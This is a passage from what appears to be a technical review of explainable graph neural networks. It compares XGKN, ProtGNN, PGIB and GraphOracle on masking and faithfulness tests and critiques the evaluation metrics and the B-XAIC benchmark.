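| A1, BAMultiShapes | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.22 (ProtGNN) |
| A1, MUTAG | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 (GKNN) |
| A2, BA-2motifs | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.80 (GKNN) |
| A2, BAMultiShapes | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 (GKNN) |
| A2, MUTAG | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 (GKNN) |

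XGKN's clearest gain is in A1 on BAMultiShapes. Its filters are no closer to the planted motifs than GKNN's. Its A2 on BA-2motifs has a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.01 for the other models. Proszewska and Siddharth also report better necessity scores and a closer link between filters and highlighted nodes than in earlier filter models. They made all four changes at once, so their results do not show which one helped.

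The redesign leaves the problem of equivalent filters in place. With the filter's walk tables $M_p=Z^\top W^pZ$, XGKN's kernel becomes

$$K(G_v,H)=\sum_p\sum_{u\in G_v}\left[A^p\right]_{vu}\,x_v^\top M_p\,x_u,$$

where $x_v$ and $x_u$ are the normalised features of the input's nodes. This follows from the published definition. The filter still enters only through its walk tables, so a hexagon and two separate triangles give the same response everywhere. Normalising the features does exclude the two-node stand-in for a chain of three carbons.

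Proszewska and Siddharth devised the metrics, used them to find KerGNN's weaknesses, designed XGKN to address those weaknesses, and tested it on the same metrics and datasets. That is a sensible way to develop a model, but XGKN's gains are weaker evidence than results from an independent test would be.

### Masking prototypes

Liu and colleagues ranked the prototypes of ProtGNN and PGIB by how much their weights differed between the classes. They then masked either the top prototypes or all the others, and measured how much the probability of the true class fell. They did the same with the subgraphs in their own GraphOracle. The table gives the average drop in percentage points when the top group is half of all the prototypes or subgraphs. HIN is a dataset of face-to-face contacts in a hospital, and BACE contains molecules that may inhibit an enzyme.

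| Dataset | ProtGNN, top half masked | ProtGNN, only top half kept | PGIB, top half masked | PGIB, only top half kept | GraphOracle, top half masked | GraphOracle, only top half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 3.9 | 3.4 | −0.3 | 21.5 | 32.8 | 0.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 20.9 | 0.0 |
| BACE | 12.8 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| BA-2motifs | 7.7 | 12.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
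| HIN | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 0.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the prototypes of ProtGNN and PGIB do not explain the classes faithfully. For PGIB, the two tests together fit their explanation that the model classifies mostly from the selected subgraph. For ProtGNN, the results on Mutagenicity suggest instead that the prototypes largely duplicate each other, which agrees with the redundancy that AIM found. Removing either the top five prototypes or the other five changed almost nothing, so either half is enough. The model could still depend heavily on the prototypes as a group.

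The averages could hide larger effects, because a graph whose true class gains ten points cancels one whose true class loses ten. This may have happened with PGIB on BA-2motifs, where it classified barely better than chance. The test also suits GraphOracle, because its extra loss term favours class-specific subgraphs. The table omits a sixth dataset, BA-LRP, because GraphOracle's published losses from masking there are identical to those for HIN, apparently due to a copying error.

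### Metrics without a common standard

Many papers that propose interpretable models also introduce their own measures. *From GNNs to Trees* (2025) proposes four new metrics, citing the lack of common criteria for built-in explanations. One scores an explanation by its similarity to the correct one under a random walk kernel. Without node features, and with walks of up to three steps, that kernel would again score a house above a five-node cycle, even if the cycle were the correct explanation. Dividing by each graph's similarity to itself removes this advantage but leaves the cycle and the house 99% similar, so the measure would barely penalize the wrong motif.

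B-XAIC contains 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks whose labels follow explicit rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings. Proszewska and colleagues avoid thresholds by using the AUROC, the probability that a relevant atom gets a higher importance than an irrelevant one. An explanation that gives every atom the same importance therefore scores 0.5, whatever the size of the motif. When no atom is relevant, as in the 98% of molecules without boron, they score the explanation 1 if no atom's importance is an outlier.

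ProtGNN with a GIN encoder was less accurate than GIN alone on all seven tasks. The table shows three of these tasks, scored by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally.

| Task | GIN | ProtGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Contains boron | 99.5 | 82.1 |
| Contains a pattern known to disturb laboratory screens | 91.9 | 62.6 |
| More than four rings | 99.5 | 78.7 |

On MUTAG, ProtGNN had the best accuracy of the models in the AIM study, so the accuracy lost by using prototypes was easy to miss on a small dataset.

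B-XAIC defines a faithful explanation as one that recovers the rule behind the labels, provided that the model has learned the rule. This works well for detecting boron, since a network can hardly be right 99% of the time without using the boron atom. The definition is less safe for detecting more than four rings. A connected molecule has more than four rings exactly when it has at least four more bonds than atoms, so a network can solve the task by counting atoms and bonds. GIN scored only 70.0 when it had to find rings with more than six atoms, which such counting cannot do. If GIN does count bonds, the atoms outside the rings matter to its answer as much as those inside, and an explainer that correctly showed this would lose points.
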